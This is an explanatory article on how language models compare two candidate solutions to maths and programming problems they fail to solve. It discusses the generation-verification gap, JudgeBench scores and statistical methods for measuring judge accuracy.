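# Language models' pairwise judgements of solutions to problems they cannot solve

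## What is a model asked to do when it compares two solutions?

In a pairwise comparison, a large language model (a program that produces text in reply to a prompt) reads a problem and two solutions, then reports which solution is better. Researchers run such comparisons on essays and advice, where "better" is partly a matter of taste, and on mathematics, science and programming, where a solution can be plainly right or wrong. The difficult case is a problem that the model gets wrong itself. If its choices on such problems are still mostly right, they carry information about problems for which nobody has an answer key.

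The central claim in Dong, Zhang and colleagues' *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (2026) is that a model may fail to produce a correct final answer to a difficult mathematical problem and yet compare two solutions reliably. They link this to the generation-verification gap, the difference between how well a model checks solutions and how well it produces them, and cite earlier work on learning from preferences in support.

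A model's choices have three main uses: selection, training and measurement. In selection, a model writes many attempts at a problem, and comparisons decide which attempt to keep. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for code and mathematics. For training, *Varying Shades of Wrong* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) had models rank incorrect answers, then trained a model to favour those ranked less wrong. For measurement, Dong and colleagues combine a model's choices with its own answers to estimate its accuracy from few questions. A bad choice in selection means submitting the wrong solution, and in training it rewards the worse one, but the measurement method needs only choices that correlate with whether the model answers correctly.

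### Terms and a worked example

The model that compares the two solutions is called the *judge*, and the solutions are called *candidate solutions*. Each candidate solution has a *reasoning chain* (the written steps) and a *final answer*. The judge's choice is its *verdict*, which can be the first solution, the second or, if the prompt allows it, a tie. The candidate solutions may come from the judge itself, other models or people. The judge usually doesn't have the correct answer. When a researcher supplies it along with the solutions, it is called a *reference answer*.

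One example problem is to count the integers from 1 to 1000 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. Four possible solutions follow.

| Solution | Reasoning chain | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Start with 1000, take away the 500 multiples of 2 and the 200 multiples of 5, then add back the 100 multiples of 10, which the two subtractions removed twice | 400 |
| B | Start with 1000, take away 500 and then 200 | 300 |
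| C | Start with 1000, take away the 500 multiples of 2 | 500 |
| D | A number qualifies if its last digit is 1, 3, 7 or 9, which gives 4 numbers in every ten | 400 |

The correct answer is 400. B doesn't account for numbers such as 10 and 20 being multiples of both 2 and 5, and C leaves out the 5.

### What the prompt contains

Under Dong and colleagues' main prompt, a judge comparing A with B would receive the question, the two solutions labelled 1 and 2, and an instruction to decide which is better based on whether the final answer is correct, how clear the reasoning is and how complete the solution is. The judge must choose one of the two, without the option of a tie, and give a reason in a sentence or two. For a robustness check, the same researchers wrote a second prompt in which only the final answer counts, and clarity and style matter only where they affect correctness. This prompt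 permits ties but gives conflicting instructions for handling them, with one line telling the judge to break ties at random and another to report them as ties.

Other researchers word the task differently. Singh and colleagues ask the judge to rate each solution from 1 to 10, and the solution with the higher rating wins. In their mathematics prompt, the judge grades only the final answer and may use the reasoning chain only as evidence of whether to trust that answer. In an earlier template, from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) let the judge declare a tie and warn it not to be swayed by the order or length of the answers. The prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) allows a tie only when the responses are truly indistinguishable.

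These details change what a verdict means. A judge that has to choose between A and D, both correct, will pick one on clarity or length, so its verdict is not evidence about correctness. When the judge reasons also matters. Singh and colleagues have the judge write out its checks before it gives any rating. Dong and colleagues' format puts the preference before the explanation, so a model that does no reasoning before its visible reply must choose immediately. A judge that can reason first may solve the problem again while comparing the solutions.

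The main alternative to a pairwise comparison is a *pointwise score*, a grade or a correct/incorrect label for one solution that the judge sees alone. School marking works this way, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026) studies a similar task, in which a judge scores a single student's solution against a rubric and a reference answer, with partial credit for steps. A pointwise score rates a solution on some scale, whereas a pairwise verdict only puts two solutions in order, so A may be incorrect even when the judge is right to prefer it to C.

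Seeing both solutions also helps the judge locate the possible error. A and B match until A adds back 100, so the judge can focus on whether that step is correct. If it saw only B, it would have to detect that a step was missing.

Pointwise scoring and pairwise comparison can select different solutions, as two programming problems from Singh and colleagues show. The judge was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. For each problem, it had also written 16 candidate solutions, of which only one was correct. On the first problem, the model gave the correct program 8 out of 10 and an incorrect one 10 out of 10 under the pointwise prompt, but a series of comparisons ranked the correct program first. On the second, all 16 programs scored 10 out of 10 under the pointwise prompt. The pointwise method selected the correct program only because it broke ties by taking the first program in the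 list, while the comparisons selected an incorrect one. These two examples are weak evidence about which format is better in general.

Comparing every pair of solutions also takes more computation than scoring each one separately. Sixteen solutions need 16 pointwise scores but form 120 pairs, so researchers who use comparisons to select a solution usually compare only some of the pairs.

### Right-wrong, wrong-wrong and right-right pairs

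Two solutions, A and B, form a *right-wrong pair* if exactly one of them reaches the correct answer. When solutions are judged by correctness, that one is better, so a researcher with the answer key can count how often the model's verdicts are right. That share is the *comparison accuracy*, and guessing gives 50%.

B and C form a *wrong-wrong pair*, so comparing them requires a definition of "better". Both answers miss by 100, so they are equal whether the standard is correctness of the final answer or distance from the truth. But B's method is nearly right and lacks one correction, while C leaves out half of the question, so most teachers would give B more marks. Depending on the standard, a judge that prefers B has either responded to a real difference or broken a tie arbitrarily.

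Yao and colleagues deal with this by choosing tasks with a reasonable stand-in for how wrong an answer is. If the shortest route through a network has length 5, a proposed route of length 8 counts as less wrong than one of length 11. On a puzzle with three blanks, they count how many blanks an answer fills correctly. They acknowledge that these measures are imperfect. The counting question shows one way they can fail, since a numerical distance ignores the method. Accuracy on wrong-wrong pairs is therefore measured against a chosen stand-in and is not directly comparable with accuracy on right-wrong pairs.

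A and D are a *right-right pair*. Dong and colleagues give a real example, a problem about the price of 16 glasses at $5 each when every second glass costs 60% of that. Both solutions get $64, and the judge prefers the first because it explains the meaning of "every second glass". That reason is sensible but unrelated to which answer is right.

The solutions in a right-right pair can still differ in whether their arguments are correct. Suppose a fifth solution makes B's omission and then miscalculates 1000 − 700 as 400. Its final answer is correct, but its argument is not. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 reasoning chains that contained an error but reached the correct answer. In 22 of them, the error did not undermine the conclusion: eight errors were in a line of exploration or were repaired later, seven concerned side claims, and seven were calculation slips that did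 not affect the requested conclusion. The other two chains lacked a valid argument for their answer. The sample is small, but it suggests that a flawed chain with a correct answer more often contains a harmless error than reaches its answer by luck. A reference answer does not help a judge find such errors, because the final answer matches it.

Judges may respond far more to the final answer than to the reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) reports a test in which researchers planted errors in mathematical solutions and had three models accept or reject each solution on its own. Reasoning errors that left the final answer correct barely changed the acceptance rate. Replacing only the final number cut it from 93% to 18% for V4-Flash, from 98% to 34% for Qwen3.6, and from 90% to 71% for R1-distill. When the researchers carried the wrong number through the whole solution,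 so that the reasoning and answer agreed, acceptance rose again to 25% for V4-Flash and 54% for Qwen3.6. The judges seem to have been partly detecting a mismatch between the steps and the final answer. Results might differ when models compare two solutions, but these are a reason to distinguish a right answer from a right argument, and "right" in a right-wrong pair refers to the final answer.

### What it means that a model cannot answer

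Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can answer 400 on one attempt at the counting question and 300 on the next. "The model cannot answer this" may therefore describe three different situations.

The weakest sense in which a model "cannot solve" a problem is that one sampled attempt was wrong. A stronger sense is that the model's *pass rate* is low. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines the pass rate on a problem as the probability that a single sampled attempt reaches the correct answer, and estimates it from 64 attempts for each model and problem. The strongest sense is that the pass rate is zero, so no number of attempts would produce the correct answer.

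A low pass rate is hard to tell apart from a pass rate of zero. If a model's pass rate is p and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, a formula that *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives for a single problem and then averages over a set. With a pass rate of 5%, eight attempts all fail about two times in three, while 256 attempts include at least one success with probability of about 0.999998. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), a paper about training models with rewards for correct answers, concludes that problems with no success in eight attempts include some that the model can sometimes solve. More attempts reduce the uncertainty but don't remove it, since even 64 failures out of 64 are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a pass rate of up to about 4.6%.

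The distinction affects how much a good verdict proves. A judge with no ability to compare solutions could solve the counting question afresh each time, pick the solution that agrees with its own result, and guess when neither does. If its pass rate is 60% and its wrong results never coincide with the wrong candidate solution, it will choose correctly between A and B 80% of the time: 60% from solving the problem, and half of the remaining 40% from guessing. If the one attempt on record happened to be wrong, a researcher could report 80% comparison accuracy on a problem the model "failed", when the model had only been given a second try. The same procedure gives 52.5% with a pass rate of 5%, and 50% with a pass rate of zero, so 80% accuracy in those cases would be much stronger evidence that the model can compare solutions.

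The distinction also affects what verdicts can be used for. At a low pass rate, there is a correct solution to select, as in the two programming problems with one correct program out of 16. At a pass rate of zero, all of the model's own attempts are wrong, so even a perfect judge cannot select a correct one, and the attempts cannot supply a right-wrong pair for training. Unless a stronger model or a person provides a correct solution, the judge can only compare wrong solutions with each other.

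Published experiments sometimes describe different situations in similar words. Yao and colleagues imitate tasks with no available correct answers by sampling ten answers to each problem and discarding the correct ones, but the model could solve some of those problems part of the time. In their main experiments, Dong and colleagues record one answer per problem from the model under test and take the candidate solutions from other models, so a failure in their data is a single wrong attempt. The term *failed problem* likewise means only that the judge's own final answer to the problem was wrong. With 64 attempts per problem, Zhou and colleagues can separate occasional failure from near-certain failure much better, but the verdicts they collect label each solution as correct or incorrect instead of comparing two solutions.

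## Why might a model compare well where it fails to solve?

The hope that a model can compare solutions it could not have written rests on the more general idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one. This is true of only some problems, and much of the work that researchers cite to support it tested something else.

### Checking and solving

Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 requires a search, but checking 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. Anyone who can check an answer can also find one, at least in principle, by testing pairs of numbers one by one. The difference between the two tasks is therefore the amount of computation the search takes, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out. Whether a solver can in general avoid such a search is the P versus NP question in theoretical computer science.

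The generation-verification gap applies this idea to a single model. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. In a factual gap, a model recognises a fact it fails to recall. A computational gap concerns problems like the factoring example and matters most for mathematics and programming. In an aesthetic gap, a model prefers writing that is better than its own.

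They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and the models consistently learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. They also asked GPT-5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score half the time, but it accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected an incorrect one 88% of the time. If it judged both scores for each game separately, and a coin toss settled the cases where it accepted or rejected both, it would pick the right one 84% of the time. Even if it were always right on the half it could recall, it would have to be right on about 68% of the rest. This suggests that the model can recognise some scores it can't recall, though the size of the gap depends on how plausible the false scores were, and remembering a score is a different task from working out an answer.

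Checking can also be harder than solving. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of producing two networks with different structures. A solver can give them different numbers of links, while a checker who receives an arbitrary pair may have to rule out a hidden match. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2026) similarly notes that some false claims violate arithmetic or a well-documented fact, while detecting others takes as much expertise as producing the correct answer.

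### Where the idea comes from

Dong and colleagues cite two papers from OpenAI for the view that checking is simpler. The earlier is *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, in which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) call verification "a simpler task than generation in general" but assume this without testing it separately. They had a model write 100 solutions to each of several thousand school-level problems, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained another model, the verifier, to predict the labels. Letting the verifier choose among 100 solutions to a new problem helped about as much as making the original model 30 times larger.

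The verifier had learned from an answer key, so its success doesn't show what an untrained judge can do. The verifier also may not have checked the reasoning closely. Small verifiers worked well on the solutions of a much larger model, which led Cobbe and colleagues to suspect that they relied on "relatively coarse heuristics". Accuracy started to fall when the verifier had more than 400 solutions to choose from, probably because the larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it scored highly.

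The later paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), moved from judging final answers to judging individual steps. The team collected 800,000 human labels for steps in mathematical solutions and trained a model based on GPT-4 to predict them. When this model chose among solutions, the chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. This verifier was also specially trained, and neither team tested whether a model can judge solutions to problems it cannot solve.

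Dong and colleagues trace the idea of the gap to a different line of work, on learning from human preferences, by Christiano, Stiennon, Ouyang, Rafailov and their colleagues. In that work, people choose between two outputs, such as two summaries of a text, and training steers a model towards the kind they chose. This shows that comparisons are a usable training signal. Singh and colleagues also take from it the observation that people find relative scores much easier to give than absolute ones. But the judges are people, and the method does not test whether they could have produced the outputs themselves, whereas a test of the gap has to measure the same judge on both comparing and solving.

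*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested three models on checking their own solutions to very difficult mathematics problems step by step, with human annotators supplying the correct labels. Except on a few problems, each model labelled a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is weak evidence, because a model that approved every step would label correctly exactly the steps it had written correctly, and the two shares would be equal without any checking. The result shows only that the models did better than they would have by approving every step.

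### What a judge can check in a finished solution

One bad step can ruin a long solution. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps without an error only 36% of the time, if its errors are independent. A judge can reject the result by finding one of those errors. Lightman and colleagues observe that, without an easy way to check the final answer, judging a solution amounts to finding its first mistake. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) similarly notes that a solver has to discover a chain of deductions that holds from beginning to end, while a checker only has to test a chain that is already written.

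However, errors in checking also add up. A judge that wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps will find fault with a correct 20-step solution about a third of the time. Some errors are also omissions, so they don't appear in any written step. Solution B to the counting question leaves out a step but contains no false calculation.

Sometimes a judge can skip the reasoning and test the answer, as with 89 × 97. The counting question doesn't allow this directly, since there is nowhere to substitute 400, but a judge can try both methods on the numbers from 1 to 10, where only 1, 3, 7 and 9 qualify. Solution A's method gives 10 − 5 − 2 + 1 = 4, which is correct, and B's gives 3. The judge can therefore tell that B's method is wrong without solving the original problem.

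*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes an experiment on Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. Finding one can be very hard, even though checking a proposed route is easy. The researchers trained a small language model on pairs of routes, only one of which was a Hamiltonian cycle. The model learned to tell them apart without learning to produce Hamiltonian cycles.

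One competition problem shows how far a model's abilities to solve and to judge can diverge without special training. It asks for the number of triples of non-negative integers a, b and c that add up to 300 and satisfy a²b + a²c + b²a + b²c + c²a + c²b = 6,000,000. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, attempt it 200 times. One attempt reached the correct answer, 601, while 124 gave the answer 1. The model then graded the solutions repeatedly without the answer key. The correct one scored an average of 98%, and no wrong answer scored above 76%.

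The most common wrong answer, that only one triple satisfies both conditions, is easy to refute because 100, 100, 100 and 0, 100, 200 both satisfy them. Confirming that there are exactly 601 requires an argument. Zhao and colleagues chose this problem to illustrate a success, so it shows that such a gap can occur but is little evidence of how often it does.

### What the second solution adds

Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research showing that language models often overlook errors they can identify once they know where to look. They argue that a second solution shows the model where to look, as A does for the step missing from B. When the best-scoring solutions were nearly tied and disagreed on the answer, their method had Gemini compare them in pairs, look for where they diverged and decide which was right at each point. Adding this step raised the number of correct selections from 457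 to 467 out of 500 on MATH, and from 125 to 135 out of 200 on another mathematics benchmark. Each figure comes from a single run. The model also repeated every comparison 100 times, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

A judge that finds where two solutions diverge must still decide which one is right. Zhao and colleagues collected difficult pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution left over from their experiments, and suggested in the prompt that models look for disagreements. GPT-4o chose correctly 43% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 56%, both close to chance. o1-preview, also from 2024, reasons at length before it replies and chose correctly 84.5% of the time. The hint seems to have helped mainly models that could work through the disputed step.

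The judge has another advantage when exactly one of two solutions, A and B, is right, because it can refute B and choose A without following A's argument. Chandak and colleagues use this to show that choosing the correct answer from a list is never harder than verifying answers one at a time. A perfect verifier can always pick out the correct answer, but a model that always chooses correctly from a list may not recognise a wrong answer shown alone.

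Their measurements agree with this ordering. Alibaba's Qwen models picked the correct option from a list much more often than they answered the same questions without options. When they verified each option separately, their success rate was close to their rate for answering without options, although the researchers counted a question as verified only if the model labelled every option correctly. Outside such tests, there is often no guarantee that one of the options is correct. When a model fails a problem, both of its attempts may be wrong, and refuting one is then no evidence for the other.

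### Comparing without an absolute standard

A judge can choose between two solutions without an accurate score for either. *Generating Chain-of-Thoughts with a Pairwise-Comparison Approach* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for comparisons on the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's principle that one should not solve a harder problem as a step towards an easier one. It gives Sudoku examples in which a model scored partly completed grids wrongly but still identified the more promising one.

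The *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952, makes the argument precise. It assigns each solution a utility u, a number for how good the solution seems to the judge. The probability that the judge prefers solution a to solution b is

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_a − u_b))).

Equal utilities give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both utilities does not change these probabilities, so comparisons can show only the difference between the solutions' utilities. Singh and colleagues conclude from this that absolute scores have no common scale. Their claim that any order-preserving change to the utilities is undetectable is a little too broad, because doubling all the utilities changes the probabilities in this formula.

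Suppose solution A has a utility of 7 and B a utility of 6, and the judge is sometimes strict, which lowers its score by 2. If it scores the solutions in separate calls, it may be strict with one and lenient with the other.

| How the judge sees the solutions | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, lenient both times | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Separately, strict only with A | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Separately, strict only with B | 7 | 4 | 3 |
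| Together, lenient | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Together, strict | 5 | 4 | 1 |

In a comparison, the judge's strictness applies to both solutions and cancels out, so A stays ahead by 1. With separate scores, B scores higher whenever the judge is strict only with A. If the judge is strict in a random half of all calls and the two formats are otherwise equally noisy, A wins 73% of comparisons but scores higher only 67% of the time when the solutions are scored separately.

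Comparison cancels only what affects both solutions equally. A judge that favours whichever solution comes first adds to only one side of the difference, so this bias does not cancel. The utilities describe how good the solutions seem to the judge, which may differ from how good they are. If B's shorter argument seems more convincing, comparing the two directly will make the judge choose B more consistently, whether or not B is better.

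### When the judge solves the problem itself

A judge may instead match the candidate solutions against its own answer to the problem. The judging prompt in *J-Zero* (2026) instructs the judge to do this for mathematics, by working out the answer itself and checking. Chandak and colleagues note that solving and matching is a sound way to verify answers when only one answer is correct, provided that the judge can solve the problem.

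The judge's accuracy on right-wrong pairs follows from the probability s that it solves the problem and the probability c that its answer, when wrong, matches that of the wrong candidate solution. In the earlier example with the counting question, c was zero. If the judge's answer matches neither candidate's, the judge guesses.

| The judge's own answer | Probability | Chance of a correct verdict |
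|---|---|---|
| Correct | s | 1 |
| Wrong, same as the wrong candidate's | (1 − s)c | 0 |
| Wrong, matches neither candidate | (1 − s)(1 − c) | 1/2 |

Multiplying each probability by the chance of a correct verdict and adding up gives

accuracy = s + (1 − s)(1 − c)/2.

With s = 0.2 and c = 0.3, the expected accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7/2 = 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. Matching beats guessing only if s is greater than c/(1 + c), which is about 23% for this c. With the same c, a judge that solves 80% of problems reaches 87% accuracy without any ability to compare solutions, so high accuracy over a whole benchmark is poor evidence of that ability.

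Failed problems are more informative. If the judge compares the candidates with the same wrong answer that made the problem count as failed, the first row of the table no longer applies and the accuracy is (1 − c)/2. This is 35% when c = 0.3 and cannot exceed 50% for any c. Accuracy above 50% on failed problems is therefore evidence that the judge is doing more than matching that answer.

The value of c can be high when the wrong candidate solutions come from the judge itself. In Gemini's 200 attempts at the competition problem, two random wrong attempts would agree about 41% of the time, mostly because so many ended in 1. Only one attempt succeeded, so if Gemini judged a random right-wrong pair by solving the problem again and picking the candidate that matched its answer, it would choose correctly only about 30% of the time. Yet Gemini's grades put the correct solution ahead of every wrong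 one, which matching cannot explain.

A judge may also mix the two approaches, trusting its own answer when a candidate shares it and examining the solutions otherwise. With c = 0.3, a judge that is right 80% of the time when neither candidate matches its answer has an accuracy of 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, on the problems it failed. A judge with modest accuracy can therefore be considerably better at comparing solutions than its score suggests, while having a strong tendency to repeat its own mistakes. Asking the same judge again may not correct those mistakes. In Gutiérrez's mathematical model, errors in a blind spot shared by a whole family of critics remain however many critics from that family examine the claim.

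A model can still score above 50% without being skilled at comparing solutions. The simplest explanation is that it tries the problem again, as in the first row of the table. With c = 0.3, a new attempt that succeeds about 38% of the time is enough for 60% accuracy. The new attempt may also go better than the old one because the candidate solutions suggest methods the model had not tried.

Right and wrong solutions may also differ in ways unrelated to the problem. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the correct option on multiple-choice tests without seeing the question. It was right 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options gives 10%, and 83% of the time on a version of TruthfulQA with two options. This shows that wrong answers can be recognisable by their form. The model was trained on the correct choices and saw short options instead of full solutions,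 so the result doesn't show that judges use such cues.

Answers to public competition problems are often online, so a judge might also recognise a published answer that it failed to recall, without assessing either solution. GPT-5.4 could similarly recognise many basketball scores that it failed to recall.

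## How is a comparison checked?

Researchers measure how often a judge's verdicts are right by comparing them with a standard. The most reliable standard is a known final answer, where one exists. Experts can assess the reasoning as well as the answer, and crowds of users can vote on questions that have no answer key. Without any of these, researchers can still test whether the judge's verdicts contradict each other.

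### Known final answers

When only one of two solutions has the right final answer, a program can determine which should win by checking both answers against the answer key. This takes little work and requires no subjective judgement. However, this method can't rank two wrong solutions, and it counts a solution as right even if its argument is faulty, as long as the final answer is correct.

Answer keys also contain mistakes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared JEV, a cheap commercial judge, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other models. In a sample of 990 items, one team member re-examined those that JEV or GPT-6 had got wrong according to the official labels, without seeing the labels or the models' verdicts. The sample included 240 answers from HaluEval, which tests whether a judge can tell if an answer fits the supplied evidence. GPT-6 had made 32 errors on these answers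 by the official labels but only 4 by the corrected ones, which raised its accuracy from 87% to 98%. Mistakes in the key matter most for a strong judge, because they can account for most of its few apparent errors.

### Building JudgeBench

JudgeBench is a set of right-wrong pairs for testing judges. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, built it in five steps:

1. They took difficult questions with known answers from three collections: MMLU-Pro (college-level multiple choice), LiveBench (reasoning puzzles and competition mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming contests).
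2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote several solutions to each question.
3. A program marked each solution against the key, and a smaller model marked it again. The researchers dropped solutions on which the two disagreed, because the program sometimes rejected a right answer over its formatting.
4. They discarded every question that GPT-4o had always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly.
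5. For each remaining question, they paired a correct solution with an incorrect one.

Further random filtering to balance the subjects left 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming. Both solutions in a pair come from the same model, so differences in style reveal less about which one is correct.

The fourth step selects questions on which GPT-4o is unreliable. Tan and colleagues expected that a model that can't answer a question consistently would also struggle to tell its right solutions from its wrong ones. Dong and colleagues claim the opposite. GPT-4o's results seemed to support Tan and colleagues' expectation. It scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% with one that told it to write its own answer first.

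Tan and colleagues describe the lower score as no better than random guessing, but a judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would score only 25% under their rules. They showed the judge each pair twice, swapping the solutions the second time, and gave it credit if it chose the correct solution both times, or chose it once and declared a tie the other time. A judge that always chose the first solution would score zero. One that recognised the correct solution in a third of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest would score 50%. GPT-4o judged these pairs poorly, but its score is compatible with some real ability.

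The design also puts the model that wrote the solutions at a disadvantage as a judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on 270 more pairs that the researchers made from its own solutions. GPT-4o also scored slightly lower on Claude's pairs (53.9%) than on its own, so Claude's pairs were probably also harder in general.

### Scores in 2026

Two papers from September 2026 give scores for recent models. Li and colleagues used the original 350 pairs. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 154 pairs held back from a collection of 617, which probably combines the GPT-4o and Claude sets.

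Cao and colleagues' results table has two numbers in each cell. For Kimi-K3, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the JudgeBench cell reads 93.5 → 80.5. The first number is the accuracy of the judge's own overall verdicts, and only this number describes the verdicts studied here. The second is the accuracy, on the 154 pairs, of a weighted sum of the judge's comparisons on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity, level of detail and correctness of the final answer. The researchers fitted the weights so that the sum would match the benchmark's labels.

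| Judge | Tested by | Pairs | Orders shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Tan and colleagues | 350 | Both | 56.6% |
| o1-preview | Tan and colleagues | 350 | Both | 75.4% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Tan and colleagues | 350 | Both | 80.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Li and colleagues | 350 | One | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Li and colleagues | 350 | One | 90.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Li and colleagues | 350 | One | 93.1% |
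| Qwen3.5-4B | Cao and colleagues | 154 | One | 81.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Cao and colleagues | 154 | One | 90.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | Cao and colleagues | 154 | One | 93.5% |

The 2026 scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the judge saw each pair in only one order, instead of having to choose correctly in both. Random guessing therefore scores 50% instead of 25%, and a judge whose choice would change if the order were swapped still gets credit half the time. But the different scoring can't account for most of the rise from 56.6% to 93%. Unless a judge that scores 93% in one order does much worse in the other, it would score well above 80% under the stricter rule too. Errors in the key don't explain the best scores either. GPT-6 and JEV disagreed on 69 of the 350 pairs, and the blinded check supported GPT-6 on 57 of them and JEV on one.

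### Can the judges now solve the questions?

A score of 93% is evidence of comparing without solving only if the judge can't solve the questions. Tan and colleagues tested four models from 2024 on both comparing and solving.

| Model | Solved the question | Judged the pair correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% |
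| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% |

The paper concludes that the abilities to judge and to solve are highly correlated. Four similar pairs of totals are weak evidence for this, because they don't show whether a model judged correctly on the questions it solved. The totals also hide large differences between subjects. In mathematics, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 37.5% of the questions and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly, while in programming it solved 64.3% and judged only 26.2% correctly.

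Recent models can probably solve most of these questions, because GPT-4o answered each one correctly at least once and models have improved greatly since 2024. The questions have also been public for about two years, so the answers may be in newer models' training data. A judge that solves 90% of the questions would score 93.5% by matching alone, according to the matching formula from the previous section with c = 0.3 as before. Kimi-K3 got the same score. It may well judge differently, but we can't tell from its JudgeBench score.

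*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that, on questions with a single answer, matching is all a judge can do without a reference answer. It proposes a separate measurement of the judge's ability to solve the questions, made by having the judge answer them unaided. Any test of the opposite view needs the same measurement.

### Why failed problems need their own score

Suppose a judge solves 80% of the problems in a test. It chooses correctly in 95% of the pairs from those problems and in 45% of the pairs from the rest. Its overall accuracy is

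0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.85.

Another judge might score 85% on both groups. The two judges would have the same overall accuracy, but the first would do slightly worse than chance on the problems for which someone most needs its help, a difference that only separate scores for each group would show.

*S2J* (2025) reports enough to calculate the accuracy of a small judge, based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, separately for problems it solved and problems it failed. On the MATH competition problems, the judge solved 60.2%, misjudged 25.6% of those, and had an overall judging accuracy of 70.5%. Correct verdicts on solved problems therefore contributed 0.602 × 0.744, or 44.8 percentage points, to its overall accuracy. The remaining 25.7 points must come from the 39.8% of problems it failed, which implies an accuracy of about 65% on them. The last column below shows the same calculation for two other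 sets, assuming that all the figures describe the same attempts.

| Problems | Solved | Judging accuracy, all problems | Misjudged although solved | Implied accuracy on failed problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 60.2% | 70.5% | 25.6% | 65% |
| MMLU-Pro | 49.8% | 59.0% | 36.1% | 54% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.3% | 52.0% | 43.1% | 50% |

On GPQA, the judge seems to have had no useful ability to compare solutions to problems it failed, but on MATH it had some. It also misjudged solutions to many problems that it could solve. Zheng and colleagues found the same problem in 2023: GPT-4 misjudged answers to an elementary mathematics question that it answered correctly when asked separately. They concluded that the solutions in the prompt had misled it. A judge's overall score can therefore be low because it judges poorly on problems it can solve, or high even though it fails on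 those it can't.

### How many pairs are needed

Splitting the results leaves fewer pairs in each group. If a judge chooses correctly in a share p of n independent pairs, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 24 correct verdicts out of 40, p is 60% and the interval runs from about 45% to 75%, so the judge could be quite good or slightly worse than chance. The next table shows how many pairs it takes for the interval to exclude 50%.

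| Observed accuracy | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 381 |
| 60% | 93 |
| 70% | 21 |

A researcher planning a test needs more than 93 pairs. If a judge's true accuracy is 60%, the observed accuracy will fall below 60% by chance about half the time, and a test with 93 pairs would then miss the effect. About 194 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting it.

Only failed problems count toward the requirement. A judge that solves 90% of JudgeBench's questions fails only 35, fewer than the 40 pairs in the example. A researcher would need about 930 problems to collect 93 failed ones at that rate. As models improve, their scores on a benchmark rise, but it provides less evidence about how well they judge solutions to problems they cannot solve.

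Several pairs drawn from the same problem provide less evidence than their number suggests, because a judge that misunderstands the problem may get them all wrong. Li and colleagues account for this by treating all items from one question as a unit when estimating margins of error.

Adding more judges has a similar limitation. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, combined five small open models with two prompts each to get ten judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so by a standard approximation the ten judges carry as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. The researchers then tested whether the judges significantly preferred the better responses in samples of 100 pairs. In one category, 28% of the samples gave a significant result only when the test wrongly counted every vote as independent.

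### Experts and crowds

Many questions have no answer key, so researchers usually compare a judge's choices with people's. MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2023, established the method. They wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories from writing to mathematics, and collected answers from six models. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better.

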